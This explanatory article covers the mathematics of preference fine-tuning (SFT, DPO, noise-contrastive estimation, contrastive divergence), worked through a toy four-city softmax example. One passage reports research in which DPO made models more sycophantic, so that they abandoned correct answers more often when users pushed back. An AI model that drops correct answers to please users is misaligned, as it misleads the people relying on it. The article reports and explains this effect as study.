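# Contrastive preference fine-tuning: how positive and negative weights on outputs train a language model

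## What a weight on an output does to a model's probabilities

Contrastive preference fine-tuning is a family of methods for adjusting a language model already trained on a large body of text. Developers collect several outputs to the same prompt, sort the better from the worse, and update the model to make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. Each output has a numerical weight. An update raises the output's probability if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative, and the size of the weight sets how strongly.

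Open models increasingly go through several rounds of such training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, describes three. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to copy demonstration answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning finally trains it on scores for its own answers. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, with a last stage in which a student model writes text and a teacher model scores it token by token. All these stages apply the same kind of update with different weights.

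### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and the sum in the denominator is the normaliser. All tokens share this sum, so changing one logit changes every probability.

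Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and pretend that only four continuations exist, each a single token. The logits are invented.

| Continuation | Logit | Exponentiated | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 |
| Canberra | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 |
| Perth | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 |

The normaliser is 11.475. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all four logits would leave the last column unchanged. Sydney's logit is 1 higher than Canberra's, so the model writes Sydney, the wrong answer, about 2.7 times as often as Canberra, the right one.

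Most responses run to many tokens. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its next-token probabilities, each computed after the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Such products get tiny. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion. This is one reason to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (about −21 in this case). The gradient for a whole response is then the sum of the gradients at its positions, so we can analyze one token and extend the result to the whole response.

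### One update moves every logit

The logarithm of a token's probability is its own logit minus the logarithm of the normaliser: $\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating with respect to each logit, the first term gives 1 at $y$ and 0 everywhere else. The second gives $-p_k$ at every token, $y$ included. Together:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_k} = \mathbb{1}[k=y] - p_k$$

The gradient is a one-hot list, with a 1 in the place of $y$ and zeros elsewhere, minus the current probabilities. Suppose an update raises the probability of Canberra by acting directly on the four logits with a step size of 1.

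| Continuation | Gradient of log p(Canberra) | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | −0.644 | 1.356 | 0.353 |
| Canberra | +0.763 | 1.763 | 0.531 |
| Melbourne | −0.087 | −0.087 | 0.083 |
| Perth | −0.032 | −1.032 | 0.032 |

The gradient sums to zero, so Canberra's logit rises by exactly the total amount that the other three fall. Sydney's logit accounts for most of that fall because Sydney was the most probable. An output's probability can still rise when its logit falls. Perth's logit falls, but its probability rises from 0.0321 to 0.0324 because the drop in Sydney's logit reduces the normaliser from 11.475 to 10.984.

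The push on the target token is $1 - p_y$, so it shrinks as the model learns. If Canberra already has probability 0.99, the push is only 0.01, while a token with probability near 0 gets nearly the full push. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, describe this as both the strength of SFT and its fragility. A demonstrated token may be improbable because it carries something the model has yet to learn, or because the demonstration contains an error and the model correctly gives another token more probability, and the gradient is equally large in both cases.

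Real training differs from this arithmetic in an important way. It adjusts the network's parameters, which all prompts and responses share, and the logits move as a consequence. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one small step into factors. If the model trains on prompt $x_u$ with output $y_u$, the log-probabilities for some other prompt $x_o$ change by roughly

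$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

with $\eta$ the step size. $G$ is the loss gradient at the logits, which for SFT is the current probabilities minus the one-hot (the sign flips because a loss goes down when a log-probability goes up). $A$ depends only on the model's current probabilities for $x_o$ and converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. $K$ measures how far a lesson on one input carries over to another. The four-city sums amount to setting $K$ to the identity matrix, so that each logit moves on its own account. In a real network, learning one answer also drags similar answers along, and much of the surprising behaviour of preference training comes through this term.

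### The general weighted update

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $w_i$ for the weight on output $y_i$. One update is then

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_i w_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

A weight $w$ on an output changes the logits by $w$ times the one-hot vector for the target token minus the model's probabilities, with the weight multiplying the whole difference. The target's logit moves by $w(1-p_y)$ and every other token's logit by $-w\,p_k$. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) derives these expressions for reinforcement learning. A weight of −1 on Sydney would lower Sydney's logit by 0.356 and raise Canberra's by 0.237, Melbourne's by 0.087 and Perth's by 0.032.

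SFT is the case where every $w_i$ is +1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives this from reinforcement learning, where the weight is the advantage, usually a reward minus a baseline. If every demonstration has a reward of 1 and the baseline is 0, the result is SFT. The weight is then 1 whether the model already solves the problem nearly every time or almost never.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the parts of an objective that raise the probability of selected outputs positive learning and the parts that lower it negative learning. Most preference and reward methods combine the two. DPO, for example, gives the two responses in a pair weights of equal size and opposite sign. Weights can also vary continuously from token to token. In the distillation that Shao and colleagues study, the weight on a token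 is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so it is positive where the teacher gives the token a higher probability and negative where the student is overconfident. These weights are very uneven, and the 5% of tokens with the largest gaps accounted for 54.1% of the summed gradient size.

In many of these methods, the weight depends on the model's current probabilities. The training code computes the weight first, then treats it as a constant when differentiating the log-probability. The formula above therefore describes the direction of each step, and two methods that take the same step can have different loss functions.

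Several recent variants of SFT change the size of the weights. Li and colleagues examine three of them, DFT, ProFit and EAFT, which shrink or drop the weight on suspicious tokens according to how probable the token was or how uncertain the model was. All three keep the weight at zero or above. They can weaken a harmful lesson or skip it, but the direct push on the demonstrated token never reverses. (Li and colleagues limit the claim to this one component of the loss, since shared parameters can always carry effects in from other examples.)

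### Pairs of responses, and where they come from

Each prompt in preference data comes with two responses, a better one called "chosen" and a worse one called "rejected". A human annotator or a language model may rank the two. A cheaper method is to skip the ranking and assume that a larger model usually answers better than a smaller one. *Olmo 3* does this for the DPO stage of its reasoning models, taking every chosen response from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. DPO and several related methods also keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, typically the result of SFT. They measure how far each response's probability has moved from its probability under this copy, which is called the reference model.

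Training is on-policy when the outputs come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from another source or an older version. This determines which outputs receive weights. A hundred on-policy samples from the four-city model would contain about 64 Sydneys, 24 Canberras, 9 Melbournes and 3 Perths, so most of the weight would fall on answers the model tends to give. An off-policy dataset could instead list Perth as the rejected answer in every pair. Ren and Sutherland point out that the model likely assigns low probability to off-policy responses, both chosen and rejected, and they attribute much of the difference between on-policy and off-policy preference training to this.

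The boundary between on-policy and off-policy training is blurry. The reinforcement learning in *Olmo 3* generates text on one set of machines while another set updates the model. The report calls this setup off-policy because a sample can come from a slightly outdated version of the model by the time it is used for training. SFT trains each token after the demonstration's own preceding tokens, so even if the next token came from the model, as Li and colleagues note, its context would still be someone else's text.

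### What copying good answers leaves out

Raising Canberra lowered Sydney's logit by 0.644 because Sydney's probability was 0.644, not because Sydney was wrong. A correct continuation with the same probability, such as the first word of "the city of Canberra", would have been pushed down by the same amount. Sydney's drop therefore doesn't show that good demonstrations are enough. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes the standard training loss as giving a reward of zero to every token except the demonstrated one, so that only the softmax normalisation pushes the other tokens down.

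So training only on good outputs gives the model no direct signal about which of its likely outputs are wrong. In a real network, even the indirect pressure on wrong answers can fail to lower their probability. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M on only the chosen responses from a dataset of human preferences, and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together. Ren and Sutherland later found a milder version in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, where the log-probabilities of rejected responses rose slightly at first and then declined. Those of random strings of English words, which were already unlikely outputs, fell from the start. These are small, old models, and the size of the effect may not carry over to others. But the explanation, that a rejected answer resembles the chosen one closely enough for $K$ to pull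 it up, does not depend on the models being small.

A negative weight on the rejected response supplies the missing information. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested how much this can help by building a preference dataset from models weaker than the one they wanted to train. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 63.9 across eight benchmarks before this training. SFT on the weak chosen responses lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the same responses, paired with still weaker ones, raised it to 64.5. DPO improved on the original model by only 0.6 points, but it scored 8.4 points higher than SFT on the same chosen responses.

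Their toy experiment isolates the cause better. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially produced an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to copy answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Swapping the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairing three-heading answers with each other left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model learned the direction from rejected to chosen and went far past the chosen example, which is more encouraging when the direction is "more correct" than when it is "more headings".

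Real data contain both kinds of difference. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. For the 7B Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, although the preference data contained no overt examples of this behavior. Qwen3 32B, the source of many chosen responses, abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training only on pairs from those two models gave a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels gave 0.6%. SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

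Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain how such differences enter the training pairs. Suppose an irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, appears in 60% of the larger model's answers and 20% of the smaller model's. If the two models answer independently, a classifier that sees only bullet points can identify the chosen response, the larger model's, 70% of the time, which is one half plus half the difference between the two rates. More data from the same two models does not remove this signal. When they trained a 1B Olmo 2 model on pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge, its average over four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points; with pairs from two fixed models, it fell by 0.14 on average. Adding more source models recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models they tested, even without a judge.

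## Why lowering the rivals can raise the good output

A negative weight on a rejected response gives no direct information about what the model should write instead. Yet in experiments by Geng and colleagues, the model got worse without rejected responses and improved slightly with them. One possible cause is the softmax, which divides a fixed total of probability among all candidates for the same position.

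Each output $y$ has a score $s(y)$, which for a next token is its logit. The output's log-probability is $\log p(y) = s(y) - \log Z$, where $Z = \sum_j e^{s(j)}$ is the normaliser. Training can therefore raise $\log p(y)$ by raising $s(y)$ or by lowering the rivals' scores, which shrinks $Z$.

### Two changes with the same result

Suppose an update adds a constant $c$ to the logit of $y$ and leaves the rest alone. Another update leaves $y$ alone and subtracts $c$ from every other logit. The two resulting lists of logits differ by exactly $c$ at every token, and a constant added to all logits cancels in the softmax. So the two updates produce the same distribution:

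$$\text{softmax}(z + c\,e_y) = \text{softmax}\big(z - c\,(\mathbf{1} - e_y)\big)$$

Here $e_y$ is the one-hot list for $y$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones.

In the four-city example, raising Canberra's logit by 1 increases its exponentiated score from 2.718 to 7.389 and the normaliser from 11.475 to 16.146, so Canberra's probability becomes 0.458. Lowering each of the other three logits by 1 instead keeps Canberra's exponentiated score at 2.718 and reduces the normaliser to 5.940, which also gives 0.458. Canberra's log-probability rises by 0.66 either way. Raising its own logit by 1 adds only 0.66 because the normaliser includes Canberra's score, so the log of the normaliser rises by 0.34.

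The equivalence holds only if every rival falls by the same amount. Preference data rarely include every rival, so lowering just one of them is the more realistic case.

| Change to the logits | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Canberra +1, or all three rivals −1 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.062 | 0.023 |
| Sydney −1 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.147 | 0.054 |
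| Canberra +0.762 | 0.507 | 0.399 | 0.069 | 0.025 |

Lowering only Sydney's logit by 1 increases Canberra's probability as much as raising Canberra's logit by 0.762. (The rivals' exponentiated logits add up to 8.757 before the change and 4.086 after it, and 0.762 is the logarithm of their ratio.) But the two changes give every other city a different probability. Sydney ends at 0.40 if its own logit is lowered and at 0.51 if Canberra's is raised. Melbourne and Perth, both wrong, gain probability when Sydney's logit is lowered and lose it when Canberra's is raised. About a third of the probability Sydney loses when its logit is lowered goes to these two cities, because lowering one logit leaves the ratios among the other tokens' probabilities unchanged.

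This also limits the gain. If Sydney's logit fell without limit, Canberra's probability would approach $0.237/(1-0.644)$, or about 0.67. Removing Perth entirely would raise it only to 0.245. The possible gain from lowering a rival is therefore roughly proportional to that rival's probability. An actual update with a negative weight on Sydney also moves the other three logits, so it divides the freed probability differently than lowering Sydney's logit alone would.

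### Whole responses meet at one token

Each position has its own softmax. "Sydney" and "Canberra" compete because both could come next after the same prompt. A token after "Sydney" competes only with other tokens that could follow "Sydney".

Suppose the model writes "Sydney" with probability 0.644 and then a full stop with probability 0.9. The complete response "Sydney." has probability 0.644 × 0.9, or 0.58. If training cuts the probability of the full stop to 0.1, the probability of this rejected response falls ninefold, to 0.064. But Canberra's probability is still 0.237. The model gives the wrong city as often as before, because the lost 0.515 has moved to longer answers such as "Sydney, on the east coast".

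Two 200-token responses that differ from the first token onwards share a softmax normaliser only at that first position. Negative weights on the other 199 tokens of the rejected response move probability among different ways of continuing that response, and the softmax transfers none of it to the chosen one. If the two responses begin with the same words, they share more normalisers, but the softmax can move probability from one response to the other only at the first position where they differ.

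Some models use a single normaliser for all responses. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a globally normalised language model as one that assigns each complete string an energy, which is a score with the sign flipped, then exponentiates the negative energy and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all possible strings. If such a model started from the same probabilities as the four-city model and training divided the exponentiated score of "Sydney." by nine, the total probability of answers beginning with Canberra would rise from 0.237 to 0.49.

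The sum is hard to compute because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ strings of 200 tokens. Ordinary language models don't need to compute it. As *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) points out, if each next-token distribution sums to 1, the whole-response probabilities do too. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that an autoregressive model, which writes one token after another, loses the global energy in exchange.

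### Raising the data and lowering the model's samples

The idea of training with positive and negative examples is much older than preference data, and it came from attempts to deal with sums that nobody could compute. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_j e^{s(j)}\nabla_\theta s(j)$, which is an average of the score gradients weighted by the model's own probabilities. Therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(y) = \nabla_\theta s(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta s(y')\big]$$

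The update raises the score of the observed output and lowers the scores of all outputs in proportion to how often the model would produce them. Researchers working on Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network, called these parts the positive phase and the negative phase. If each score can be adjusted independently, the formula reduces to the one-hot list minus the current probabilities, which is the same gradient as before.

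The second term is an average over the model's outputs, so the training code can estimate it by sampling. *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning* (2019) describes this as reducing the training problem to a sampling problem. Suppose the observed answer is Canberra and the code draws one answer from the four-city model. In 64% of cases it draws Sydney, and the update raises Canberra's logit by 1 and lowers Sydney's by 1. In 24% of cases it draws Canberra, and the two changes cancel. Averaged over many draws, the update raises Canberra's logit by 0.763 and lowers Sydney's by 0.644, the same amounts as in the full calculation.

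The sampled answers here receive a negative weight only because they come from the model. No annotator has judged them, and almost a quarter of them are correct. The downward push on correct samples also matters, because it balances the upward push from the data once the model produces Canberra as often as the data contain it. In preference data, by contrast, a rejected response has been judged to be one the model should produce less.

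### Contrastive divergence

Sampling is easy for a model that writes one token at a time but much harder for one that only scores complete outputs. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, studied models that multiply the probabilities from several simple "experts" and normalise the product. For sentences, one expert might check that the tenses agree and another that adjectives come in the usual order. Each expert is easy to compute, but normalising their product requires summing over every possible sentence.

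The standard way to sample from such a model is a Markov chain, which repeatedly makes random changes to a candidate, under rules that eventually produce each output as often as the model's distribution requires. It needs only the ratios between probabilities, in which the normaliser cancels. But running the chain long enough is slow, and Hinton adds that the samples come from all over the distribution, so their variance can swamp the gradient.

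His alternative starts the chain at a training example and runs it for a single full step. The experts contain hidden variables, so the step picks values for these given the example, then picks a new output given the hidden values. The result is a "reconstruction" of the example. The update raises the score of the example and lowers the score of the reconstruction:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log f_\theta \big\rangle_{\text{data}} - \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log f_\theta \big\rangle_{\text{reconstructions}}$$

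where $f_\theta$ is an expert's probability and the angle brackets are averages. If the model is wrong about the data, the chain tends to drift away from the example in a consistent direction, and one step is enough to see which.

This update is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution to the model's distribution, minus the divergence from the one-step reconstructions to the model's distribution. The subtraction cancels the average over the model's own samples, which is hard to compute. Another term remains because changing the parameters also changes the reconstructions. Hinton dropped this term after running simulations where it was small and seldom opposed the rest of the gradient, so the justification for the method is partly experimental.

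A chain over the four cities illustrates the approximation. Each step proposes one of the other three cities at random and accepts it if it is more probable than the current one. Otherwise, the chance of acceptance is the proposed city's probability divided by the current city's. One step from Canberra stays there about 50% of the time and moves to Sydney 33%, to Melbourne 12% and to Perth 5%. On average, the update would lower Sydney's logit by 0.33 and Melbourne's by 0.12, whereas the exact gradient lowers them by 0.64 and 0.09. The one-step update is broadly in the right direction, but it lowers Sydney, the model's largest error, too little. A longer chain would close the gap.

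Short chains have the advantage of reducing random variation. A reconstruction usually resembles its training example, so much of the variation cancels between the two, which Hinton compares to using matched pairs in a clinical trial. But because reconstructions stay close to the examples, the model could give high probability to outputs far from any training example, and short chains would never reach them. Hinton thought this unlikely if the model's log-probabilities vary smoothly, and suggested running occasional long chains to find and remove such regions.

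### Noise-contrastive estimation

Contrastive divergence still takes its negative examples from the model, or at least from one step in the model's direction. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, drew them from a fixed noise distribution instead. Their method trains a classifier to tell real data from noise, using the model's scores as the basis of the classification. For a next word $w$, with $k$ noise words drawn from a distribution $q$ for each observed word, the classifier gives

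$$P(\text{real} \mid w) = \frac{e^{s(w)-c}}{e^{s(w)-c} + k\,q(w)}$$

The constant $c$ takes the place of $\log Z$, and training can learn it like any other parameter. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) explain in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* that this would fail under ordinary likelihood training, because the likelihood of the data would grow without limit as the estimated normaliser shrank. In the classification task, shrinking it also makes the classifier more likely to label noise as real, which raises the loss on the noise samples. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best classifier contains the true data distribution, correctly normalised, even though the objective doesn't require the probabilities to sum to 1.

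The noise must be able to produce everything that the data can, because nothing holds the scores down where there is no noise. Noise that looks nothing like the data also works poorly in practice, since the classifier can separate the two without learning much about the data's structure. For a normalised model and noise with the same distribution as the data, Gutmann and Hyvärinen calculate that the error variance is twice that of maximum likelihood with one noise sample per data point, and 1.1 times with ten.

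The method came to language modelling through Mnih and Teh (2012), in *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*. Computing the softmax over the whole vocabulary for every word was then a serious expense. In their version, the update multiplies the gradient for each word by

$$w_{\text{observed}} = \frac{k\,q(y)}{p(y) + k\,q(y)}, \qquad w_{\text{noise}} = -\frac{p(x)}{p(x) + k\,q(x)}$$

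where $p$ is the model's probability under the assumed normaliser. Take one noise city per observation, drawn uniformly from the four, and shift the logits so that the true normaliser is 1. An observed Canberra gets a weight of +0.51. If the noise city is Sydney, it gets −0.72; if it is Perth, which the model already considers unlikely, it gets only −0.11. Only the two logits involved move. Averaged over the noise, Canberra's logit rises by 0.39 and Sydney's falls by 0.18, well short of the exact 0.76 and 0.64. With 100 noise samples the averages are 0.76 and 0.63. Mnih and Teh show that the gradient approaches the maximum-likelihood gradient as the number of samples grows.

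Their tests on the Penn Treebank, a small corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, show how the number and source of the negative examples affect perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Lower perplexity is better.

| How the noise words are drawn | 1 per observed word | 5 per observed word | 25 per observed word | 100 per observed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
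| By word frequency | 192.5 | 172.6 | 163.1 | 159.1 |
| Uniformly | 291.0 | 233.7 | 195.1 | 173.2 |

Exact maximum likelihood reached 163.5 and took 21 hours, while noise-contrastive estimation took 1.5 hours. With only one negative, a plausible one helped far more than a random one, but the difference shrank as the number of negatives grew. Importance sampling, an older method that estimates the sum directly from weighted samples, diverged in almost every run because some of the weights became enormous. The weights in noise-contrastive estimation always have a size between 0 and 1.

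Liza and Grzes (2017), in *Improving Language Modelling with Noise Contrastive Estimation*, later reported a perplexity of 70.0 on the same corpus with a large recurrent network, compared with 78.4 for a similar network trained with the full softmax. They suggest that training with the different objective may reach a better local optimum. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the softmax figure comes from an earlier paper and their models used word vectors trained on Wikipedia.

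These savings apply only to training. As *Pragmatic Neural Language Modelling in Machine Translation* (2014) notes, the model still has to compute the full sum at test time to produce valid probabilities.

### A constant that differs between prompts

Mnih and Teh at first learned a separate normaliser for every context, then found that fixing all of them at 1 did no harm. They attributed this to the network's many parameters, which let it produce nearly normalised scores. Ma and Collins (2018) show in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* that, with the normaliser fixed, the real-or-noise classifier recovers the right distribution if the true normaliser can be the same for every context, but is not guaranteed to otherwise. This condition imposes one constraint per context, and the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length.

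A ranking objective removes the assumption. It puts the observed word and the noise words in one list and trains the model to pick out the observed one, using a softmax over the list, rather than classifying each word separately. Any constant that belongs to the context adds equally to every score and cancels, just as adding 5 to all four city logits changed nothing. Ma and Collins prove that this ranking version is consistent, meaning that it converges to the right distribution as data accumulate, even with a single noise word per example. The drawback of the cancellation is that the loss does not change when all the scores on the list shift by the same amount.

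Word2vec, a popular tool for learning word representations, uses negative sampling, which simplifies the noise correction by replacing $k\,q(w)$ in the classifier with 1. *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling* (Dyer, 2014) shows that this matches noise-contrastive estimation only if the noise is uniform and there are as many noise samples as words in the vocabulary. Otherwise, negative sampling may still learn useful representations, but its scores do not estimate the probabilities of a language model.

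### Rejected responses as samples for a normaliser

*Learning neural trans-dimensional random field language models with noise-contrastive estimation* (2017) also applies noise contrast to complete sentences. It trains a whole-sentence model by generating noise sentences of varying lengths, which avoids summing over all sentences. Preference training has a similar form. In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the chosen response is treated as the data, and the rejected response is a sample for estimating a normaliser. With one rejected response, the ranking loss is exactly the DPO loss.

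The score in that loss is a constant times the difference between the response's log-probability under the current model and its log-probability under the reference model. Ma and Collins likewise subtract the log-probability under the noise distribution from each score. The reference model therefore corresponds to the noise distribution, and does so closely if it also generated the rejected responses.

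Chen and colleagues estimate the normaliser of an auxiliary distribution, which reweights responses from a proposal distribution by their exponentiated scores. This normaliser is different from the one in the four-city softmax. The language model's next-token probabilities already sum to 1, with or without rejected responses. Chen and colleagues also assume that the chosen response is a sample from the ideal policy and the rejected one a sample from the proposal distribution. An annotator who compares two answers rejects one for being worse, so the rejected answer is no longer an ordinary random draw.

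Still, the derivation gives a reason for choosing some negatives over others. Responses with high probability under the auxiliary distribution dominate the gradient of the log-normaliser. Chen and colleagues therefore draw the rejected response from a pool of candidates with probability proportional to its exponentiated score under the current model, using a single chain step as in contrastive divergence. These "hard negatives" are the responses the model is least able to distinguish from the chosen one. In the four-city model, this would mean using Sydney rather than Perth as the negative. The paper reports better results than existing preference methods on standard benchmarks.

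The cancellation that makes ranking losses convenient also means that they constrain only the gap between scores, not their level. DPO's loss can therefore improve while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) returns to the classification form for this reason, so that the loss depends on each response's own score as well as the gap.

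### Scores that cannot move separately

Lowering the rivals' scores can substitute for raising an output's own score if training can set each score independently, but a network's parameters affect many scores at once. Lowering Sydney's logit by 1 raised Canberra's probability as much as raising Canberra's own logit by 0.762 would have. If the same update also lowers Canberra's logit, and Melbourne's and Perth's stay unchanged, Canberra's probability rises only if its logit falls by less than 0.762. For example, if Canberra's logit falls by 0.5, its probability still rises from 0.237 to 0.287, but if the logit falls by 0.9, the probability drops to 0.213.

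An upward push has a different effect under the same coupling. Raising Canberra's score by 1 also raises Sydney's by 0.9, which takes Canberra's probability to 0.274 and Sydney's from 0.644 to 0.675, while Melbourne and Perth lose probability. When the scores can change independently and all the rivals move by the same amount, it makes no difference whether training raises the good output or lowers its rivals. In a real network, that choice can determine whether the good output gains or loses probability.

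Each position has its own softmax, but all positions share the model's parameters, so an update at one position can also change the probabilities at another. Mnih and Teh note that they cannot fit each context separately for this reason. For example, an update that makes a full stop less likely after "Sydney" may also make it less likely after "Canberra", and the correct response "Canberra." would then lose probability.

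## How pairwise objectives weight the chosen and the rejected response

DPO gives the two responses in a pair equal and opposite weights. The size of these weights depends on a reference model and shrinks as training separates the responses. Both features follow from how *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the objective from a reinforcement learning problem.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

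In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to give each response a score $r(x,y)$, then train the language model to earn high scores. The reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it was trained on, so the usual objective also charges the language model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

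The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its price. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution that folds the reward into the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the normaliser that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The quantity to minimise is then the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The normaliser does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. It is the reference model tilted towards high rewards.

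Suppose the four-city model is the reference, and the reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for the other cities. With $\beta = 1$, the tilt multiplies Canberra's probability by 2.718 before renormalising, which is the same as adding 1 to its logit. Canberra's probability is then 0.458. With $\beta = 0.5$ it is 0.70, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is more than 0.999.

For whole responses, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible string, which nobody can compute. But the equation also works in reverse, giving the reward in terms of the best model:

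$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another as $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$ term, which cancels in the subtraction. In the example with $\beta = 1$, Canberra's log-ratio to the reference model is 0.66 and Sydney's is −0.34. Each is $\log Z = 0.34$ below the response's reward, so the log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

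Rafailov and colleagues then replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximise the probability of the annotators' choices. Write $a_w$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the chosen response $y_w$, and $a_l$ for that of the rejected response $y_l$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l)\big)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Its derivation assumes that the reference model wrote the responses. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference.

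### The weights in DPO

The difference $\Delta = a_w - a_l$ is the margin, and $m = \beta\Delta$ is the scaled margin inside the sigmoid. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, and the reference model is frozen, so one step of gradient descent is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

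The chosen response has a weight of $+\beta(1-\sigma(m))$ and the rejected response has the same with a minus sign. (The paper's main text has the gradient right, but its appendix prints the two terms inside the sigmoid in the wrong order.)

With $\beta = 0.1$, the paper's default, the weight starts at 0.05, because the model and the reference model are identical, both log-ratios are 0 and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If training raises the chosen response's log-ratio to +2 and lowers the rejected one's to −3, the chosen response becomes 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model and the rejected one about one-twentieth as probable. The margin is then 5 and the scaled margin 0.5, so the weight falls only to 0.038. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.062, and it can never exceed $\beta$.

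The weight falls to a tenth of its starting value when the margin reaches 29.4, which means the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has grown by a factor of about six trillion. If each response has 200 tokens, a change of 7 or 8% in the probability of each token is enough to produce that growth.

The reference model affects only the size of the weight in this update, not the direction in which a single pair pushes the model. If the weights were fixed at +1 and −1, the reference model would disappear from the update. Rafailov and colleagues tried this as a baseline, raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one without limit. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times. They blame this on lowering the rejected response's log-probability without constraint. The baseline removes both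 the fading weight and the reference model, so we can't tell from it which matters more.

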